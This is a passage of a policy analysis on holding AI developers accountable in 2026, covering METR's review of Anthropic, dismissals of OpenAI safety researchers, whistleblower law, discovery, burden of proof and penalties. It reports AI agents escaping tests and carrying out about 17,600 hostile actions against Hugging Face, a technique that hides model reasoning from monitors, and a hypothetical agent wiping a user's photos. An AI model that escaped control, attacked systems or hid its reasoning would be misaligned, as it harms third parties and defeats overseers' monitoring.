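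*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, using challenges that required the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category. Someone who saw only the AISI result might think that Astra can break into anything, while Irregular's top category alone might make it seem harmless.

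At $168 each, AISI's runs are cheap enough to make it practical to show what a model can do, but showing what it will almost never do can cost far more. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, at a cost of about $500 million.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The question matters to the public because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and write rules for it.

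METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It estimated, but was very uncertain, that AI's help with the research explained about 80% of the acceleration.

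METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published earlier because METR's access let it include models that Anthropic had not released. The interviews and staff polls were less useful. Employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered quickly and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

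The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and the report discloses that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Developers don't always cut this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

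Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The worry is reasonable, because a full explanation could speed up the race that METR is concerned about. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which of them were necessary for safety.

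METR also compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

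The public wording was literally consistent with that figure, since 1.97 is less than 2. But METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody with only the public version could have noticed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

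An earlier disagreement of this kind concerned Anthropic's February report. METR reviewed the equivalent section and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them, and it can do this work only if a developer invites it. That gives it a reason to be diplomatic, although Anthropic gave it more access in August even after it published a critical review in May. Developers also have reason to be careful, since METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" but excluded categories such as the designs of its models,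 according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

### What the law promises employees

Employees can know about a danger before there is any incident to investigate. In a letter to OpenAI in October 2026, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that executives had replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter in August, and no test of a released model would have uncovered them.

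California's SB 53 lets certain employees sue if their company punishes or silences them for reporting a danger. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

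An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee considerably, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its motives.

Critics think the law covers too few people and too few reports. It protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. It leaves out an accountant who learns that the company has cut its testing budget, or a contractor who reads the logs. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers. The threshold for catastrophe is also high, so an employee worried about a break-in that nobody would expect to kill people or cost $1 billion would need to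 show a breach of the Act instead. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but only when they report a suspected breach of the law, and a dangerous experiment may be legal.

SB 53 also does not protect reports to journalists, campaign groups or independent evaluators. A researcher who told the attorney general about a hidden incident would have a strong claim to protection under the law, but one who told METR would need some other source of protection.

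### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni also helped investigate. Wang had helped organise staff at the leading companies who wanted AI development to slow down.

The dispute began with a leak to The Information, a technology news site, which reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began an investigation and came to suspect Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of being the source. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs, so Korbak had worked with him. According to The Wall Street Journal's account, carried by Hindustan Times, security staff asked to see the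 researchers' personal phones and found that some researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential.

OpenAI has published no detailed evidence, and the two sides disagree about nearly everything that matters.

| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | A manager told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details | The three broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
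| Balesni | The company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups; he says he shared a proposal with Greenblatt only after getting permission and removing secrets | Their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email by mistake and reported it, after asking OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access | The access itself was not the problem |
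| Disappearing messages | Korbak calls them a normal security practice | OpenAI had not approved the app, but this was not the only reason |
| Motive | The company put its own interests before safety | The dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote "talking to METR was my job". He believed that OpenAI had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but didn't say what it was.

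OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting the designs of its models. One of the researchers' own arguments gives a reason for secrecy, since details of a technique that hides a model's reasoning could help rivals copy it. A company may also have good reasons not to publish evidence about former employees. But this secrecy means an outsider can't tell whether the three people OpenAI dismissed had mishandled secrets or had been too open with an investigator.

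It is also unclear whether SB 53 would help the researchers. Their contact with METR is not a protected report. Their warnings inside the company might be protected if they concerned a catastrophic risk and went to someone with authority to act. If they were, OpenAI would have to prove that it had other reasons for its actions. No court appears to have considered the question.

The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, and Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with those assessors. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and said it was completing contracts with assessors. On 22 October it disclosed the three-week test of its monitoring system, so it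 had not cut METR off, although METR said OpenAI had removed some of the findings.

The members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI asked for answers by 13 November on what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Individual members can't compel a company to reply, but a congressional committee can subpoena the records and the people involved.

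## How can a dispute be decided when the model cannot be fully tested?

A judge can't put off a case until a reliable test for frontier models exists. In an ordinary civil case, the side that sues must show that its account is more likely than not to be true. If the judge can't tell whether a model is dangerous, the side that called it dangerous loses, even if there is little evidence because the developer withheld it. Courts and legislatures have several ways of easing this rule, and public representatives have begun to try most of them against AI developers.

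### Suing over what the company said and did

Some claims don't depend on what a model can do. If a developer promises that its staff watch its agents at all times, and the rota shows nobody on duty at weekends, the promise is false whether or not the agents are dangerous. California's and Florida's cases against OpenAI both rest partly on claims of this kind. The Florida Attorney General's office pleads "upon personal knowledge" only about OpenAI's public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes the rest but can't yet vouch for it.

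Advertising law goes further. Since 1972, the Federal Trade Commission has treated it as unlawful for a company to make a factual claim about a product without first having a reasonable basis for it. An official can therefore win by showing that the company had no evidence, without proving the claim wrong. California lets its attorney general demand the evidence behind an advertisement, but private groups do not have this power. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio* (2003), a campaign group sued a maker of homeopathic remedies and argued that the company should have to prove that they worked. The appeal court left the burden of proof on the group, which had not tested the remedies and lost.

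An attorney general could use the same power against a developer that advertises its assistant as thoroughly tested. It is less clear that the power covers a technical safety framework, because the company doesn't write one to attract customers.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing new models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. California's Supreme Court has accepted that kind of loss as enough to sue. Much of their evidence was already public, including incidents in which models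 attacked other people's computers and warnings from the companies' own leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

The nonprofits face the same problem as the eight states that sued over ChatGPT, because an order has to fit the wrong they prove. A broken promise would hardly justify halting all development, and Amodei's forecast about AI in general doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits also allege a public nuisance, citing future harm as well as past incidents. That would support a broader order, but it again raises the question of how likely the harm is.

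### Making the developer hand over its records

The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft shows what discovery, the exchange of evidence before an American trial, can achieve against an AI developer. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and other publishers joined it. They wanted to know how much of their work OpenAI had used to train its models and how often ChatGPT repeated it to users, which they could learn only from OpenAI's files.

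The fullest account of what followed is News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion asking the court to punish OpenAI, so it gives only their side. In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to search its training data. The court had OpenAI set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on computers OpenAI provided. The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. In November, they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one of the machines.

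The dispute over ChatGPT's conversations lasted even longer. In January 2025, the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting chat logs that might contain their articles. On 13 May, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the logs it would otherwise delete. The order stood until October, when the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025).

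The publishers had asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, calling that "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her rulings in January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

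Her reason would matter in a safety case too. Chats that contain no copied text can still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading newspapers, which bears on OpenAI's defence that its copying was "fair use". Similarly, to calculate how often agents escape from tests, a state would need the logs of runs without escapes as well as those with them.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025 with 19 billion redactions, an average of more than 1,200 in each of about 15.4 million logs. Wang called the sample "unusable". A more readable version arrived on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

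The publishers say that in April an OpenAI witness admitted under oath that the company had been able to search its logs all along. By June 2023, before any of the publishers sued, OpenAI had collected 78 million conversations to check how often ChatGPT repeated copyrighted text. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its search ability or breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). It accuses the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*) and says it spent millions of dollars on discovery.

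The process did uncover evidence that no test of ChatGPT could have shown. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes internal messages unsealed in September 2026. In them, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products, which were "largely substitutive". Microsoft's data showed that readers clicked through to the Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine.

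This took nearly three years, and in early November 2026 the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). By their count, getting the evidence took at least 14 motions and 11 hearings. They also had to guess what to ask for. They found the name "Giraffe", OpenAI's project for studying repeated text, in a list of search terms that OpenAI had emailed in June 2024, and spent much of the next two years finding out what it was. A state investigating dangerous tests would face the same problem, and the developer would release several new models in the meantime.

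Disclosure can also harm people outside the case. The May 2025 order made OpenAI keep conversations that users had chosen to delete, and those users were not represented in court. OpenAI (2025) argued that the scale of the disclosure was out of proportion to the needs of the case. Stein accepted that the users' privacy mattered but thought that the limited sample, the removal of personal details and a confidentiality order protected it.

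### Drawing a conclusion from missing evidence

In *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and wouldn't give them back. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should assume it was of the finest quality and set the damages to match. This is an adverse inference, a conclusion drawn against a party that has withheld or destroyed evidence.

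Modern American federal courts are more cautious. If a party loses electronic records it should have kept, and this harms the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to repair that harm. The judge can tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, the penalties can be harsher, and the judge may treat a disputed fact as proved.

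In 2023, a judge applied the rule on lost records to Google in a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had brought over Google's app store. Google's system had deleted many internal chats because it erased them after a day unless employees changed the setting. The judge told the jurors that they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google. They found for Epic, although they also had plenty of other evidence.

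The publishers say that deletions and errors led OpenAI to replace about a tenth of the 20 million logs. They have asked the court to find that the full logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise. Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accused OpenAI of two years of "making misrepresentations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

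How much a developer's refusal to hand over safety records should count against it depends on how often developers with harmless records would also refuse. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's records are damaging. Suppose also that developers withhold damaging records 80% of the time, and harmless ones 40% of the time to protect trade secrets. Out of 1,000 such developers, 240 of the 300 with damaging records would withhold them, and so would 280 of the 700 with harmless records. About 46% of the developers that refuse (240 of 520) would therefore have damaging records.

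On these numbers, the refusal raises the judge's estimate from 30% to 46%, which is still not "more likely than not". It could tip the balance when combined with other evidence. For example, if an employee also gave an account that was twice as likely to arise if the records were damaging than if they were not, the estimate would rise to about 63%. However, the result depends heavily on how often innocent developers would also refuse.

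| How often developers with harmless records withhold them | Chance that withheld records are damaging |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30% |
| 40% | 46% |
| 10% | 77% |

A refusal is therefore stronger evidence against a developer when the court can keep secrets well, because an innocent developer that trusts the court has little reason to refuse.

An adverse inference can't help if the developer never tested its model for an ability, because there are no results to withhold. A developer whose system deletes logs automatically can say that it was protecting users' privacy. The inference is also vague. A judge might conclude that the missing logs would have shown more escapes than the developer admitted, but could not tell whether there were 100 or 1,000.

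### Moving the burden of proof

European law offers a claimant similar help without requiring proof of bad intent. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products, including software, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but Articles 9 and 10 make each of these easier to prove.

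Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an AI agent to tidy her home computer, and it wipes 20 years of family photographs. She shows the court the empty folders and the agent's own summary of what it did, which is enough to make her claim plausible. Under Article 9, the court must then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the logs, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes the agent was defective.

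Even if the developer hands over a million lines of logs that no expert can interpret, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect when proving it would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely. The court must also presume that the defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. An obvious malfunction in normal use, or a breach of a safety rule meant to prevent the same kind of damage, also creates a presumption of defect. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

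The directive eases the burden because manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person", as quoted in National Law Review. European judges had already moved in this direction. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes a 2015 case about a group of pacemakers and implanted defibrillators with an unusually high failure rate. The EU's Court of Justice held that each device in the group could count as defective without proof that the particular device was faulty. That reasoning suits AI, because every copy of a model is the same. The woman in Lyon could point to other customers whose files the agent had wiped.

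The directive is much less useful against a danger to the general public. It compensates people for death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the nurse whose details leaked through her nephew's assistant couldn't claim the $3 she spent on a new card. A company such as Hugging Face can't claim under it. A manufacturer avoids liability if it shows that it never put the product on the market or into service, which would normally protect a developer whose unreleased model escaped from a laboratory.

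Developers can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Since nobody can fully test a frontier model, a developer might argue that many of its faults were undiscoverable. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness, which don't require a defective product. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in such claims (Council of the European Union, 2024). A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's carelessness had caused what the system did. That could have helped a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system, for example. The Commission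 announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claimants depend on the ordinary law of their own country.

### Orders before trial

A judge can also act before knowing who is right, through a temporary order, or preliminary injunction, that lasts until the trial. In a 1986 dispute between two suppliers of medical products, the American judge Richard Posner reduced the decision to a formula, which for a public case would be:

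P × harm to the public > (1 − P) × harm to the developer

P is the chance that the public's side will win at trial. The harm to the public is what people would lose if the judge wrongly refused the order, and the harm to the developer is what the company would lose if the judge wrongly granted it. Harm counts only if a later judgment can't repair it.

Suppose a state wants to keep a model off the market until trial. The state has a 20% chance of winning, the public stands to lose $300 million, and the developer stands to lose $40 million. The public's side of the formula is 0.2 × $300 million = $60 million, and the developer's side is 0.8 × $40 million = $32 million. The public's side is larger, so the judge should grant the order even though the state will probably lose the case. With these stakes, any chance of winning above about 12% would be enough.

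The judge still has to estimate the risk to use the formula, because the $300 million figure depends on it. If the state means a one-in-ten chance of losing $300 million, the expected harm is $30 million. The public's side of the formula then falls to $6 million, and the judge should refuse the order. But the judge could consider a smaller order that makes the developer let an outside expert test the model for a month. If that cost the developer $5 million, its side of the formula would be only $4 million, and the judge should grant the order. The test would also produce some of the evidence missing from the case.

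Federal courts apply the formula less freely. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted limits on the US Navy's use of sonar in training, which they said injured whales. Lower courts imposed limits, but the Supreme Court lifted them. It held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The plaintiff must also be likely to win at trial, so a 20% chance of winning would not be enough.

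California makes it easier for governments to get an injunction before trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county tried to stop a waste company from using a site in ways the county said its zoning rules didn't allow. The state's Supreme Court held that when a government enforces a law that expressly provides for injunctions and shows a reasonable probability of winning, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the actual harms on both sides. The Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions, so the rule could apply to Bonta's case against OpenAI, though the four nonprofits couldn't use it.

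In August 2020, a San Francisco judge relied on this rule to order Uber and Lyft to stop treating their drivers as independent contractors. An appeal court suspended the order while it considered the case, then upheld it in October. Less than two weeks later, voters passed a measure exempting the companies, which together with other app firms had spent more than $200 million campaigning for it. The state had won on the law at every stage, but the order affected almost no drivers.

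A quick decision isn't guaranteed either. Florida's request for a temporary order against OpenAI was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times. In March 2025, a federal judge refused Musk's request to freeze OpenAI's restructuring but offered to bring the trial forward to that year, according to *Американський суд відхилив клопотання Ілона Маска про блокування комерціалізації OpenAI*, a Ukrainian report by Головне в Україні that cites Reuters. The trial took place about six months after OpenAI completed the restructuring.

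### Letting a few people see the secrets

All these methods work better if someone on the public's side can read the developer's records in confidence. Courts have several arrangements for this.

| Arrangement | Who sees the secret evidence | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Protective order (in Britain, a confidentiality ring) | Named lawyers and outside experts | The public, and often the client |
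| Neutral expert | A specialist whom the judge appoints | Possibly both sides' own experts |
| Special advocate (Britain) | A security-cleared lawyer acting in one party's interests | That party and its ordinary lawyers |
| Outside adviser (US surveillance court) | A cleared lawyer or technical specialist assisting the judges | The people under surveillance |

Courts routinely issue protective orders, and parties usually obey them. In Apple's patent case against Samsung, however, Samsung's lawyers breached one by sending Samsung staff a report that included confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. The court made the law firm pay more than $2 million of its opponents' costs.

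A more common complaint is that protective orders hide too much. In 2019, Reuters found that judges had sealed evidence about public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest product-defect cases of the previous 20 years, usually without explaining why. In the Times case, the public can read quotations from internal documents in the publishers' briefs, but the documents themselves remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*. An attorney general can work well under such an order because the office's lawyers can read everything, but a campaign group's lawyer may learn something alarming and be unable to tell the group.

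American federal judges can appoint neutral experts but seldom do. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center in the early 1990s, only about one judge in five had ever appointed one. In 1996, a judge in the silicone breast implant cases appointed a panel of four scientists to assess whether the implants caused diseases of the immune system. Two years later, they reported that the evidence didn't support a link. The panel was useful because the studies it needed already existed. A neutral expert on a frontier model would often have to run the tests, and would need a judge to order the developer to cooperate. Many of the people best qualified to do this have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

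Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, mainly for cases in which the government wanted to deport someone on secret evidence. The advocate can challenge that evidence and argue that some of it doesn't need to be secret. But after seeing it, the advocate can't discuss it with the person without permission. A suspect might have a good explanation for being in a certain flat on a certain day, but the advocate can't ask for it. In 2009, Britain's highest court held that people facing severe restrictions on their liberty must learn enough of the case against them to answer it.

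The record of special advocates is mixed. Most of them told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair, even though their job was to take part in them. Closed hearings can also prove unnecessary. In a 2013 case brought by Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, the Supreme Court insisted on reading a secret judgment and then said that nothing in it could have affected the outcome. A court would need a new law to use the procedure against an AI developer, because the 2013 act that extended it to civil cases covers only national security.

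The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, used to hear almost entirely from the government. Since 2015, it has kept a list of at least five outside advisers and normally appoints one when a case raises a new or significant legal question. In 2018, advisers argued that the FBI was breaking the law in how it searched for Americans' communications in data collected by targeting foreigners. The court largely agreed, and the FBI changed its rules after losing an appeal the following year.

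The advisers help less when a case depends on facts. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. No adviser had taken part, because the applications raised no new question of law. A dispute over a dangerous model would depend mostly on facts, such as what the logs show and whether the tests were good enough. A special advocate for the public would therefore need an engineer with the same access, and enough time to read the logs.

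### What developers say against these methods

Even a well-run court can leak a trade secret, and the company may never recover the secret's value, as developers object. But courts have long ordered companies to disclose very valuable secrets. In 1985, a federal judge ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formula, under strict limits, to the lawyers and experts of bottlers who were suing it. Coca-Cola still refused. The Product Liability Directive tells judges to weigh the protection of trade secrets and lets them impose special confidentiality measures, but it doesn't let a company withhold evidence because it is secret.

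The security objection is more serious because stolen model weights or a detailed log of a successful attack could help criminals, while a stolen formula costs a company money. Each additional lawyer or expert with a copy makes a theft more likely. Letting experts inspect the material on the developer's premises avoids the copying, but it can give the developer control over the inspection. In the Times case, OpenAI controlled the machines, the software and the schedule. A court could reduce this problem by putting a neutral expert in charge of the inspection room. It could also order the developer to run an outsider's tests and hand over the complete results without releasing the weights.

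Developers also argue that these methods punish them for uncertainty that nobody can remove. No company can prove that a model will never cause a disaster, so every developer would lose if judges presumed danger wherever proof of safety was missing. This is a good argument against a general presumption of danger, but the existing rules are narrower. An American court draws an adverse inference about records that a party had and should have kept, and the European presumptions apply only after a person has suffered damage. The temporary-order formula also includes the harm to a developer that turns out to be innocent.

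The objection still applies when the records are complete but don't settle the question. Whoever bears the burden of proof then loses, through no fault of their own. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense if it could have reduced the uncertainty cheaply, for example by running another week of tests. It makes less sense if the answer would have required three million runs and half a billion dollars.

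Lawsuits may make companies less candid, and may also make them test less. The AI Act's duty to test the most advanced models reduces the second risk. If a European court accepted such a duty as a safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, it would presume that a product was defective if the developer had broken that duty. A developer would then gain little by skipping a required test to avoid having a bad result to disclose.

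## What powers, staff and money does a representative need?

A legal duty to test a model does little for the public unless someone can demand the results and understand them. No public representative in the disputes over OpenAI has been able to do both properly. California sent subpoenas and got back a few dozen redacted messages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the engineers to show that Astra could take over a well-secured network, but no power to make OpenAI act on the finding.

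### Who holds which powers

Each row of the table lists a power that someone needed in these disputes. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and also tests models by agreement with their developers.

| Power | State attorney general | European Commission | AISI and CAISI | Utility consumer advocate | Campaign group |
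|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and test results | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, with fines for refusal | No | Yes, as a party to a price case | Only once it has a case in court |
| Order records kept | Can warn; a judge orders | Yes, for products built on the company's own model | No | Through the regulator | Through a judge |
| Test the model | Products on sale; otherwise through a judge | Yes, including the weights | With the developer's consent | Can hire experts | Products on sale |
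| Protect sources | California protects some employees who report | Anonymous reporting tool | No | No | No |
| Stop conduct quickly | Asks a judge | Can block a release itself | No | Asks the regulator | Asks a judge, if it has standing |
| Impose penalties | Asks a judge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Check compliance afterwards | Under a court order or settlement | New demands and tests | Can retest by consent | At the next price case | Reads what the company publishes |

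The Commission has nearly everything listed in the table. It must hear the company's side before it decides, but nobody has a right to argue the public's side in the same proceeding. The utility advocate has that right, but it gets most of its power from the regulator whose case it joins.

The timing of these powers also matters. An order to keep records has to come first, because automatic log deletion can destroy evidence within days. The Commission's power to order this applies to products, so it may not cover an internal experiment. In the United States, 15 attorneys general could only warn OpenAI to preserve its records, and did so 13 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

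The US federal government can also stop a release quickly. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that American export restrictions delayed Anthropic's Mythos model because of concern about its hacking ability. This power may protect the public, but a campaign group can't argue that the government misapplied its criteria if nobody outside the government knows them.

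### What would a penalty cost OpenAI?

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of its two defendants. If each of the 80 losses of control counts as one violation, the total is 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion from July to September 2026, about $75,000 a minute, so it would earn back the penalty in a little over five minutes.

The state could instead count the agents that attacked Hugging Face, or the roughly 17,600 actions it says they carried out (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). It could also count the people OpenAI's safety promises misled. The figure of one million readers in the last row is invented.

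| One violation is | Number | Total for two defendants | OpenAI's revenue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control | 80 | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
| An agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million | 46 minutes |
| A hostile action by an agent | 17,600 | $88 million | 19 hours |
| A person who read a misleading promise | 1,000,000 | $5 billion | 46 days |

In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who had heard false statements, however many statements that person had heard. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation.

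That way of counting suits a false promise better than an escape. A judge may doubt that 17,600 automated actions over a few days are 17,600 separate business practices. The $2,500 is also a maximum. The judge has to consider how serious the conduct was and how much the defendant can pay, and the constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total. A total in the billions is therefore unlikely, but $400,000 is close to the least the state could expect if it proved all 80 incidents against both defendants at the full rate. In Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maximum is higher, at $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

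SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about 13 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total also depends on how violations are counted. If the state proved that OpenAI had broken its safety framework in 80 separate ways, the maximum would be $80 million, but if it proved one continuing failure to monitor agents, the maximum might be $1 million. Amendments cut the maximum per violation from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the penalties in SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed, as up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $300 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one.

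The EU's AI Act avoids the counting problem by setting its maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover for a company of OpenAI's size. With revenue of $10 billion a quarter, that would be $1.2 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The Act uses the previous financial year's turnover, so the maximum would be lower for a company that is growing fast.

Whether a penalty deters a company depends on the chance that it will have to pay. If a developer would save $20 million by running a dangerous test without better containment, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an official will find out and win, the penalty must be above $80 million for the expected penalty to exceed the savings. At the same odds, a $1 million penalty deters only shortcuts that save less than $250,000. Good access to the company's records raises the chance of detection, so a representative who has it can deter more with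 the same maximum penalty.

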